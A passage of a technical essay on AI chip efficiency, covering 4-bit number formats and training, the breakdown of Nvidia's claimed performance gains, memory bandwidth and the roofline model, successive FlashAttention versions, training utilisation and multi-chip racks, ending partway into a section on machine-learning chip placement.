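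FP4 has only 15 distinct values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and the negatives of the last seven. The numbers in a neural network span a far wider range, so the chip stores a scale factor with each small block of numbers and multiplies by it afterwards. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a 2025 Nvidia report, describes two such formats. MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 gives each block of 16 numbers a scale in E4M3, plus one FP32 scale for the whole matrix. Including the scales, MXFP4 takes about 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 about 4.5 (Huang, Chen and colleagues, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, 2026).

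Suppose the largest number in a block is 9. A scale of 1.5 would map it to 6, the largest FP4 value. E4M3 can represent 1.5 exactly, so NVFP4 stores the 9 without error. MXFP4 has to round the scale up to 2, which turns 9 into 4.5. The nearest FP4 value is 4, so the chip reads the number back as 8. Both formats have larger relative errors for small numbers. In NVFP4, anything below about 1/24 of the largest number in its block becomes zero.

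### What each halving saves

A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, while an adder's size grows only in proportion to the number of bits. Dally lists 0.2 pJ for an 8-bit integer multiplication and 3.1 pJ for a 32-bit one, a ratio of 15.5, close to the 16 expected from the square law. The 32-bit multiplier takes up 12 times the area of the 8-bit one.

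A floating-point multiplier adds the exponents and multiplies the fractions, including a leading 1 that the format doesn't store. With that extra bit, FP32 needs a 24 × 24-bit multiplier and FP16 an 11 × 11-bit one. Under the square law, the FP32 circuit should be 4.8 times as large as the FP16 one, and Dally's figures give 4.7.

| Format | Bits to multiply | One-bit products | Saved since previous row |
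|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 × 24 | 576 | – |
| FP16 | 11 × 11 | 121 | 455 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 × 4 | 16 | 105 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 × 2 | 4 | 12 |

The multiplier still shrinks fourfold from FP8 to FP4, but by then it is so small that other parts of the calculation use most of the energy. The chip has to add the products at higher precision than the inputs, or rounding errors would accumulate. By Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplication takes 3.7 pJ and an FP32 addition takes 0.9 pJ. Switching the multiplication to FP16 and keeping the FP32 addition cuts the total from 4.6 to 2.0 pJ, a factor of 2.3. Even if the multiplication then used no energy, the total would fall by at most another factor of 2.2. Real designs can add several products together before the final FP32 addition, which reduces the energy used for addition but does not eliminate it.

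Memory and data traffic fall in proportion to the number of bits. An NVFP4 number takes 3.6 times less space than a BF16 one, and moving it takes correspondingly less energy. Training saves less memory than this, because it needs more than one copy of the weights. Nvidia's 4-bit training method keeps the main weights, their gradients and the records of the optimiser (the program that updates the weights) in FP32. With the usual two records per weight, these take 16 bytes per weight. The working copy adds 2 bytes in BF16 or 0.56 in NVFP4, so switching to NVFP4 reduces the total by only 8%.

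Peak speeds don't follow the square law either. Nvidia's GB200 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones and 4-bit numbers four times as fast. A likely reason is that the wires to the arithmetic units carry a limited number of bits per cycle. Six-bit numbers run no faster than 8-bit ones. The later GB300 multiplies 4-bit numbers six times as fast as 16-bit ones. Halving the number of bits can therefore more than double the speed if the chipmaker devotes more of the chip to the shorter format.

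Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings. Two more would take them to 2 bits, which can represent only four values, and then to 1 bit, the minimum. If each of those two halvings doubled the speed, the remaining gain would be fourfold. The memory saving would be smaller because the block scales don't shrink. With NVFP4's half a bit of scale per number, storage would fall from 4.5 bits per number to 2.5 and then 1.5, a threefold reduction.

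Designers can also represent numbers more accurately with the same number of bits. Dally proposes logarithmic numbers, which turn multiplication into addition and spread rounding errors evenly. In his comparison of 4-bit formats, the largest error was 33% for integers, 13% for floating point and 9% for logarithms. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, since the chip has to convert them back first.

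### One instruction, many multiplications

A matrix unit multiplies two small matrices with one instruction. Nvidia calls its version a tensor core. Google's TPU uses a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours on every clock tick. The first TPU's grid was 256 by 256, so the chip could read an input once and use it in 256 multiplications.

Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes 30 pJ, so an instruction that performs more operations has less overhead per operation. The first three rows of the table use Dally's energy figures, and the last two extend them to larger matrices, assuming the overhead stays at 30 pJ.

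| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Energy per operation (pJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 | – |
| Sum of four products | 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 1.09 | 4.1 |
| 8 × 8 matrices | 1,024 | 880 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| 16 × 16 matrices | 8,192 | 7,040 | 0.86 | 1.03 |

The assumption is generous, since larger matrices contain more numbers to fetch. Larger units also waste work when a matrix doesn't fit. A matrix 300 columns wide needs two passes through a unit 256 wide, which leaves 41% of the unit's columns empty over the two passes.

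Shorter numbers make larger instructions worthwhile again. If 4-bit arithmetic reduced the 110 pJ in the third row to 27.5, the instruction would still use 30 pJ, so the total would fall from 140 to 57.5 pJ, a 2.4-fold gain in energy efficiency instead of a fourfold one. Also moving to 8 × 8 matrices would raise the gain to 4.5-fold. Each improvement restores some of the other's value, but once numbers stop getting shorter, enlarging the instructions further saves little energy.

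### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Dally's chart shows peak chip speed, in trillions of operations per second, rising a thousandfold in a decade. He gets that figure by multiplying the gains from number formats (16 times), complex instructions (12.5), manufacturing (2.5) and sparsity (2).

| Chip | Year | Peak | Gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | – | 32-bit arithmetic |
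| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7 | |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 | Tensor cores |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit tensor cores |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8 | Structured sparsity |
| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2 | FP8 |

These are a vendor's figures for its own products, and the split is approximate because it depends on how one assigns gains that several changes produced together. For example, the factor of 16 for going from 32 to 8 bits matches the square law for multipliers, but the factor would be 4 if speed only doubled each time the number of bits was halved. Most of the gain from extra transistors is also counted under headings other than manufacturing. The chips' power draw tripled, from 235 to 700 watts, so performance per watt rose by a factor of about 340.

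The thousandfold figure is for inference, which means running a finished model, as Merritt notes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's write-up of the talk. Training uses dense matrices and has mostly used 16-bit numbers. Under those conditions, the H100's peak is about 1,000 trillion operations per second, or 250 times the K20X's 32-bit peak. With dense matrices and 8-bit numbers (FP8), the H100's peak is 500 times that of the K20X.

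Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity are largely one-time gains. Together they account for a 400-fold improvement, or 8.6 of the ten doublings. Manufacturing is the only one of Dally's four factors that engineers can improve again with each generation, though each improvement now brings less. Chipmakers and critics disagree about how much more the one-time sources can provide. For number formats, that depends on how few bits training can work with.

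### Structured sparsity

Nvidia's chips since the A100 can double their peak speed if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two with their positions and skips the zeros. Dally lists sparser patterns as a future direction. These could raise the speedup beyond twofold, but only for models that still work with so few nonzero weights.

Training has made little use of the feature. Developers usually can't tell which weights a model can do without until they have trained it. Training also uses each weight matrix a second time with rows and columns swapped, and a pattern that holds along the rows may not hold along the columns. None of the 4-bit training methods described below uses the feature.

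Mixture-of-experts models skip work in a way that suits training better. They divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The chip can multiply the chosen experts as ordinary dense matrices, so skipping the rest requires no special circuits.

### A forecast of 7 to 8 bits

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, predicted that 7 to 8 bits would be best for training. They trained 465 language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits, most of them with 30 to 220 million parameters, and checked the results on models of up to 1.7 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mainly its weights.) They found that training with fewer bits had the same effect as removing parameters. A model with $N$ parameters, trained throughout with $P$ bits, performs like one with

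$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1-e^{-P/\gamma}\right)^3$$

parameters, where $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because rounding affects the weights, the intermediate results and the attention mechanism separately.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that training cost is proportional to the product of parameters, training data and bits. For a given amount of data, the best format then maximises $(1-e^{-P/\gamma})^3/P$, which peaks at $P = 1.9\gamma$. An optimum of 7.5 bits implies a $\gamma$ of 3.94, the value used to calculate the table.

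| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Effective parameters per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.38 |
| 6 | 48% | 1.34 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.09 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.53 |

By this formula, a 4-bit model needs 3.7 times as many parameters as a 16-bit one to reach the same quality, and a 3-bit model needs 6.3 times as many. Kumar and colleagues concluded that number formats might have to stop getting shorter before they drop below 4 bits.

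The ranking depends on the assumed speed of each format. If 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit, as on the GB300, the figure for 4 bits rises from 1.09 to 1.64 and exceeds the figure for 8 bits. Kumar and colleagues also fitted the formula only to integer formats and a single model design. They warned that changes to the design could close much of the gap, and later work on 4-bit training has depended on changes to the training method.

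### Making 4-bit training work

The usual test compares a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with that of a similar model trained in a longer format. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed within 1% of an FP8 model's for most of training and ended just over 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. On programming, the 4-bit model scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia thinks may be noise.

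Nvidia used four techniques, and leaving out any of them raised the loss:

- It kept 16% of the linear layers, the ones that do most of the matrix multiplication, in BF16. Most of these were at the end of the network. With every linear layer in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss shot up instead of falling.
- It gave weights one scale per 16 × 16 square instead of one per row of 16. The weights then round to the same values when training swaps rows and columns.
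- It mixed the numbers in some blocks by adding and subtracting them in a fixed pattern, called a Hadamard transform, with random sign changes. A block with one 16 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen numbers of size 4, which FP4 handles easily. Both inputs to a multiplication undergo the same mixing, so it cancels out in the result.
- It rounded gradients at random. A value of 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is right. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and such errors would add up over many steps.

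NVFP4's finer scales also helped. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, its loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

Nvidia then applied the method to much larger mixture-of-experts models, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In October 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the method with newer techniques, including a more accurate alternative to random rounding. All the runs in the table used NVFP4.

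| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss | Compared with | Linear layers kept in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% | FP8 | 16% |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | 120 billion (12 billion per token) | 25 trillion | no full comparison | – | last 15% of network and some others |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion per token) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | short BF16 runs | last 15% of network and some others* |
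| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 | last 15% of network |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion per token) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 | last 15% of network |

*For Ultra, Nvidia specifies only "higher precision".

The figure for Ultra is less certain than the others. Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, rather than training a second Ultra entirely in BF16. Each copy started with weights from 4-bit training, so it may not reach the loss of a model trained in BF16 from the start. For the first two copies, the gap also widened during the test, from under 0.3% to about 0.34%.

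Ultra's training diverged twice. Nvidia traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a switch from FP32 to BF16 for summing the output layer's gradients. BF16 has so few fraction bits that 1 plus 0.003 gives 1, so small contributions disappeared. Going back to FP32 fixed it. Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests FP4 wasn't sustaining it, although the earlier 4-bit training could still have contributed. Nvidia worked around it by returning to an earlier checkpoint, starting the final phase of training early and ending at 20 trillion tokens.

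In Super, 7% of the weight gradients were exactly zero by the end of training. In a test, a smaller model had three times as many zeros with NVFP4 as with BF16, because FP4 rounds very small gradients to zero. The rounding did no obvious harm. When Nvidia switched a copy of Super to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens, its loss improved but its test scores didn't.

Larger models seem to tolerate short numbers better. Ultra's gap was smaller than those Nvidia reported for smaller models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that in models of 10 to 324 million parameters, the gap shrank as training computation increased, but that some gap remained in models of up to 124 billion parameters.

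Longer training can have the opposite effect. When Agrusa and colleagues put every linear layer of their 8-billion-parameter model in FP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with their improved method. In their experiments, the ranking of methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first. Short experiments are therefore weak evidence. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), for example, reports a gap of only 0.84% with attention and the optimiser also in FP4, but for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 64 billion tokens. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, gaps after 160 billion tokens ranged from 0.87% to 6.5% depending on the method.

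### What 4-bit training is worth

These experiments provide much more evidence about accuracy than about speed. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), a study on Huawei chips, simulates FP4 with BF16 arithmetic, so it can't measure any speed-up. Huang and colleagues at Nvidia report that pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 is 1.9 times as fast with NVFP4 as with FP8.

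Making up for the higher loss requires more training tokens, which offsets some of that speed-up. In Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, 36% more tokens made up for a loss gap of about one percentage point. If the same rate held elsewhere, a gap of 0.4% would require 13% more tokens and leave a speed-up of 1.7, while a gap of 1.5% would require nearly 60% more and leave 1.2. The rate comes from a single model and probably varies with model size. Training may also need fewer extra tokens in practice, since most test scores barely changed.

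The layers that stay in BF16 limit the gain further. If they account for 16% of the work and FP4 is six times as fast as BF16, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 3.3 times. Doubling the speed of the other layers with 2-bit numbers would raise that to 4.3 times, only 1.3 times as fast as with FP4.

Nobody has shown that 2-bit arithmetic can train a large model. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reviews studies of models with three-valued weights and up to 3.9 billion parameters, and of models with 1- to 4-bit weights and up to 8 billion parameters. One study it covers got better results by training at full precision for about 90% of the budget before switching to low-bit weights. Models with weights of 2 bits or fewer also needed more data.

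Shortening only the weights doesn't make training cheaper, because the chip still does the multiplications in the longer format, as Kumar and colleagues point out. The benefit comes when running the finished model, which takes up less memory. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for instance, stores over 90% of its parameters in MXFP4, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Even if 4 bits is the practical limit for training arithmetic, reducing memory use and data traffic will remain worthwhile, because they make up a larger share of the total cost as arithmetic gets cheaper.

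## Moving data and keeping the chip busy

An arithmetic unit can only work on numbers that have reached it. On an AI chip, most of these numbers start out in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, or on another AI chip. If arithmetic gets faster but the connections to memory and other chips don't, the units are idle more of the time.

Wulf and McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1995. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in its cache and fetches the other 20% from external memory. If each fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching averages more than one cycle per operation, so faster arithmetic gains nothing. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Gholami, Yao and colleagues repeat this argument and measure the trend over 20 years. Peak FLOP/s in servers tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links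 between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, peak FLOP/s grew 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. Part of the growth in FLOP/s comes from using shorter numbers, which also take up fewer bytes, so the gap is smaller if bandwidth is measured in numbers delivered instead of bytes.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has grown more slowly in recent AI chips. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and memory bandwidth about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The table lists the specifications behind those ratios, with link speeds given for one direction.

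| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 7.2× |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 4× |
| Links to nearby chips (trillion bytes/s) | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 3× |
| Peak FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth | 156 | 295 | 281 | 1.8× |

Over these four years, arithmetic speed grew about 2.7-fold every two years, memory bandwidth twofold and link bandwidth 1.7-fold. All of the growth in the last row came with the H100. From the H100 to the B200, memory bandwidth kept up with 16-bit arithmetic speed.

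### The roofline model

How much the memory gap matters depends on how often a program reuses each number. Its arithmetic intensity $I$ is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model states that

$$\text{attainable FLOP/s} = \min(\text{peak FLOP/s},\ \text{bandwidth} \times I)$$

On a graph of speed against intensity, this is a rising line that becomes flat. For the B200, the line flattens at 2,250/8, or 281 operations per byte. Memory limits programs below that intensity, and arithmetic limits those above it.

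Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $2n^3$ operations. With 16-bit numbers, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least $6n^2$ bytes, so the intensity is at most $n/3$ operations per byte. The B200 therefore needs matrices at least 844 wide to reach its peak.

| Task on a B200, 16-bit numbers | FLOP per byte | Attainable (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
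| Adding two matrices | 0.17 | 1.3 | 0.06% |
| Large matrix times one vector | 1 | 8 | 0.4% |
| Two 256 × 256 matrices | 85 | 683 | 30% |
| Two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 2,731 | 2,250 | 100% |

Doubling the chip's peak would speed up only the last of these tasks, and doubling its memory bandwidth would speed up only the first three. The model gives an upper limit because it assumes the chip moves data and calculates at the same time without delays.

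A language model that writes one token at a time for one user does the second kind of work. Gholami and colleagues found that GPT-2 took far longer to generate text on an Intel processor than BERT-Base took to read text of the same length, although the two models need about the same number of operations. Training processes many tokens at once, so it mostly multiplies large matrices, but between those multiplications it does simpler steps similar to the work in the first row.

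Shorter numbers raise a chip's peak speed and reduce the data it has to move. If 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit, and each number takes 4.5 bits including scale factors, the chip has to reuse each number only 1.13 times as often as with 16-bit numbers to stay busy. On the GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast, the figure is 1.7 times.

Some designers avoid HBM. Groq's chips hold all their data in on-chip SRAM and read it at about 80 trillion bytes per second, ten times the B200's memory bandwidth. But each chip has only a few hundred megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model needs well over a hundred of them. SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking, so newer manufacturing processes don't make this approach cheaper.

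### Attention and the first FlashAttention

The attention mechanism is an example of how programmers get around a memory limit and then meet another limit. For each token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies every query by every key to get a score for each pair. A step called softmax then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in its row. The model uses these weights to average the values.

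A standard program writes the scores to memory, reads them back for the softmax, then writes the weights and reads those back. That moves 8 bytes per score in 16-bit arithmetic. With queries and keys 128 numbers long, a common size, the two multiplications take 512 operations per score, so the intensity is 64 operations per byte. Under the roofline model, an A100 could reach at most 41% of its peak on this program, and a B200 at most 23%.

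*FlashAttention* (2022) removed this traffic by working on small tiles that fit in on-chip memory. Softmax seems to rule that out, because it needs the total of a whole row and, to avoid overflow, the row's largest score $m$. FlashAttention keeps running versions of both. When a new tile brings scores $s_j$, the program updates

$$m' = \max(m, \max_j s_j), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}$$

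where $\ell$ is the running total, and it rescales the running average of the values by the same factor $e^{m-m'}$. For scores of 1 and 2, $m$ is 2 and $\ell$ is 1.37. If the next score is 4, $\ell$ becomes $e^{-2} \times 1.37 + 1 = 1.19$, exactly what the whole row would have given at once. During the backward pass, in which training calculates gradients, the program works out the scores again instead of storing them. It does more arithmetic and still finishes sooner.

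With 8,192 tokens, the intensity rises from 64 to as much as 4,096, far more than any current chip needs. The new program was two to four times as fast as standard ones, but Dao (2023) reports in *FlashAttention-2* that it reached only 25–40% of the A100's peak. Other delays had replaced memory traffic as the main problem.

### Four versions on three chips

Dao made three changes for the second version. The A100 does 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other 32-bit arithmetic, so he removed some of the rescaling, which took 16 times as long per operation. He also divided the work along the length of the text. The first version assigned each attention head (one of several copies of the calculation that run side by side) to one of the chip's 108 processor blocks, so one long text with 16 heads left 92 blocks idle. Finally, he split the work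 within each block so that its parts exchanged less data. The top speed rose from 124 to 230 trillion FLOP/s, according to Stanford CRFM's *FlashAttention-2* (2023).

On the H100, whose peak is more than three times the A100's, the same program reached just 35% of peak. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues traced part of the shortfall to exponentials, which a small separate unit calculates at 3.9 trillion per second. Each score needs one exponential and 512 operations of matrix multiplication, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. A program that does one and then the other can't exceed two-thirds of the peak. Shah and colleagues therefore had two groups of threads take turns, so that one calculated exponentials while the other's multiplications ran. In one test this raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion FLOP/s. With further overlap,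 FlashAttention-3 reached 740 trillion at first and 840 trillion in its final version.

The B200 doubled the matrix arithmetic speed of each processor block but did not speed up the exponential unit or the on-chip shared memory. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the clock cycles for one tile of 128 queries and 128 keys. In the forward pass, the multiplications and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, and shared memory takes 768. In the backward pass, the multiplications take 2,560 cycles and shared memory takes 3,328, so even with perfect overlap the matrix units would be busy only 77% of the time.

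The fourth version calculates 10–25% of the exponentials on the ordinary arithmetic units, with a polynomial that is accurate enough once the result is rounded to 16 bits. It rescales only when the largest score has grown enough to change the result by a factor of more than 256. In the backward pass, pairs of processor blocks share their inputs, which cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles and raises the ceiling to 95%.

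| Version | Chip | Fastest speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 124 | 25–40% | Tiles instead of stored scores |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 230 | 50–73% | Better division of work |
| 2 | H100 | about 350 | 35% | |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | 840 | up to 85% | Softmax during multiplication |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | up to 71% | Fewer exponentials on the special unit, less shared-memory traffic |

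On each chip, successive versions of FlashAttention bring smaller gains. Version 2 was 1.9 times as fast as version 1 on the A100, which left room for at most another factor of 1.4. On the H100, version 3 first doubled the speed of version 2 and then gained another 14%. For the B200, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over version 4 across 24 cases, although one type of calculation became 1.5% slower. In one profiled case, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing every idle cycle would add only 3.7%. This estimate counts only clock cycles, so it excludes any speed lost when the chip slows its clock to stay within its power limit.

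Attention code written for one chip uses a smaller share of the next chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-2 reached 73% of the peak on the A100 but 35% on the H100, and FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 at all. A B200 version written in Triton, a general language for GPU programs, was less than half as fast as FlashAttention-4, and so reached at most a third of the peak. Attention ran seven times as fast with FlashAttention-4 on the B200 as with FlashAttention-2 on the A100, and the peak rose by almost exactly the same factor. Three years of programming had kept the share of peak level, and without that work most of the added computing capacity would have gone unused.

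Chipmakers have also sped up exponentials. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), the B300 calculates 32 per cycle in each processor block, twice as many as the B200. This halves the time for exponentials in the tile above to 512 cycles and makes multiplication the limit again. But *FLAMIA* introduces attention programs that use 4-bit numbers. If 4-bit multiplication is six times as fast as 16-bit, the multiplications take 171 cycles and the exponentials are again the limit, taking three times as long.

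### Utilisation in real training runs

Attention is only one part of training. The most detailed public record of whole runs is *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. It tracks the utilisation of the same H100 cluster as Nvidia updated its software.

| Model and number of H100s | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), 128 chips, January 2024 | 34% | 29.5% |
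| The same, December 2024 | 54% | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, 64 chips | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, 2,048 chips | 53.7% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3 405B, 576 to 2,304 chips | about 54% | about 43% |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's own run, 16,000 chips | 41% | – |

In 2024, software alone made 16-bit training 57% faster and 8-bit training 34% faster. Nvidia's engineers combined small steps into larger programs and rewrote the code that exchanges data between chips to use fewer processor blocks. The 8-bit improvement cut the cost from 72 to 54 cents per million tokens. Progress then seems to have slowed. For the smaller Llama 3 8B, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after the H100 went into mass use. The two results come from different models, so they are weak evidence of a plateau.

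Training used a smaller share of the H100's peak speed when the arithmetic got faster. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles that peak, but according to the December figures, it made training only 1.46 times as fast. Energy per token fell by about the same factor, from 3.63 to 2.46 joules.

These figures are close to a best case, because they come from Nvidia's own benchmarking scripts, run on an Nvidia cluster. In an earlier test, one of Google's H100 services got 10% less than the average for models of about 70 billion parameters and 15–20% less for mixture-of-experts models. Meta's utilisation fell from 41% to 38% when it trained Llama 3 405B on texts of 131,072 tokens, which it had to spread over 16 servers.

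Utilisation has not risen steadily across chip generations. Dao trained GPT-style models at 72% on A100s in 2023. The best H100 results in the table are around 54%, and the Beam model ran at 21% on B300s in 2026. The models and cluster sizes differ too much for a fair comparison, but the newer chips have not made it easier to stay near the peak.

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can make a run at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, at the same peak and for the same required arithmetic. The practical limit is lower, since well-tuned matrix multiplication alone reaches 80–85% of the H100's peak, according to Shah and colleagues. Going from 40% to 85% would make a run 2.1 times as fast. If a run repeats some arithmetic to save memory, the repeats don't count towards utilisation, so repeats that add 20% to the work limit it to 83%. GPT-3 training would have reached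 85% after one more year of gains like 2024's, and a third such year is impossible.

### Linking 72 chips

A large model has to be spread over many chips, which then exchange intermediate results at every layer. In the usual H100 server, fast links connect eight chips and give each one 450 billion bytes per second in each direction. Traffic between servers goes over a network that gives each chip 50 billion bytes per second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack extends the fast links to 72 chips and doubles their speed.

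The larger group mainly removes the network between servers as a bottleneck. Mixture-of-experts models depend heavily on that network because each token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts and back. An expert made of three matrices with an inner width of 2,048 performs about 3,070 operations for every byte that the chips send. An H100 can do 19,800 operations in the time its network link takes to send one byte, so if every message crosses between servers, communication takes over six times as long as the experts' arithmetic. With a GB200's faster links, communication takes 0.9 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chip could in principle do both at once without waiting for data. Good software sends fewer messages between servers than this example assumes, which reduces the GB200's advantage.

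Models that use all their weights for every token have less to gain. Llama 3 405B's utilisation stayed at about 54% on 576 to 2,304 H100s, so the network can't have been slowing training much more as the cluster grew. Splitting a calculation over more chips can also reduce efficiency. For GPT-3, the benchmark divided each layer among four chips, even though eight shared fast links, because narrower slices of a matrix have lower arithmetic intensity.

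Patel and Nishball estimate that the rack's total cost of ownership per chip is also higher, at 1.6 times that of an H100. Its peak 16-bit speed per chip is 2.5 times as high, so a model that reaches 54% of peak speed on H100s would cost the same to train on the rack if it reached 34% there. As of August 2025, no developer had completed a large training run on these racks, and the copper connections inside them still failed often.

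The step from 8 to 72 chips may be a one-time gain, because it let a very large model fit within one group of chips. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An eight-chip H100 server holds 640 gigabytes, and a GB200 NVL72 rack holds about 13,000. The rack also has room for the keys and values of earlier tokens, which a model must keep while it generates text, as it does at length in reinforcement learning. Once a model and its working data fit comfortably, a larger group adds little. Nvidia's planned NVL576 rack, which has 144 chip packages despite its name, would then help much less than the NVL72 did.

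This argument assumes that models grow no faster than the racks. Developers also adapt their models to the hardware, and Patel and Nishball expected significant gains from models designed for larger groups of chips. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) also predicts that delays, bandwidth and coordination between chips will become the main constraints as models spread over more chips.

For models of today's size, most of the benefit from a larger group is probably a one-time gain, but link speed has to keep rising with arithmetic speed, however large the group is. If the next chip doubled its peak arithmetic speed and kept the same links, communication in the example above would take 1.8 times as long as the arithmetic, and the chips would again have to wait for data.

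## Placing circuit blocks with machine learning

Data also has to travel within a chip, and the distance depends on where designers put the circuits that exchange it. Since 2020, Google has used machine learning to place some of the circuits in its AI chips. It reports wires up to 6.2% shorter than those in its engineers' layouts. Outside researchers dispute how good the method is, but even if Google's figure is right, the shorter wires would save only a few per cent of a chip's power.

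### What a placement program arranges

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block holds up to a few hundred macros (large ready-made pieces such as memory arrays) and millions of standard cells. The netlist specifies which parts must be wired together, and each connection is called a net. The placement program gives every part a position, and other software then routes the wires.

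The usual score for a layout is its half-perimeter wire length. For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the connection points and adds its width to its height:

$$L = \sum_{\text{nets}} \left[(x_{\max}-x_{\min}) + (y_{\max}-y_{\min})\right]$$

Points at (1, 2), (5, 3) and (4, 9) give a length of 4 + 7 = 11. For two or three points, this equals the length of the shortest wire that runs only horizontally and vertically. Nets with more points may need a longer wire.

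Wire length is a proxy for power and delay. A longer wire has more capacitance, so each signal uses more energy. It also has more resistance, so the signal arrives later. Software can calculate wire length in milliseconds, while commercial design tools need hours, and sometimes over a day, to work out the power and timing of one layout. But a layout with a short total wire length can still be poor. If too many wires cross the same spot, the router can't fit them in, and a single long wire on the slowest path can limit the clock speed, however short the others are.

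No program can try every layout. Ariane, an open-source processor that researchers often use as a test, has 133 macros in its usual version. On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, there are about $10^{388}$ ways to assign them to different squares, before anyone places a standard cell. Conventional programs search for a good layout in three main ways:

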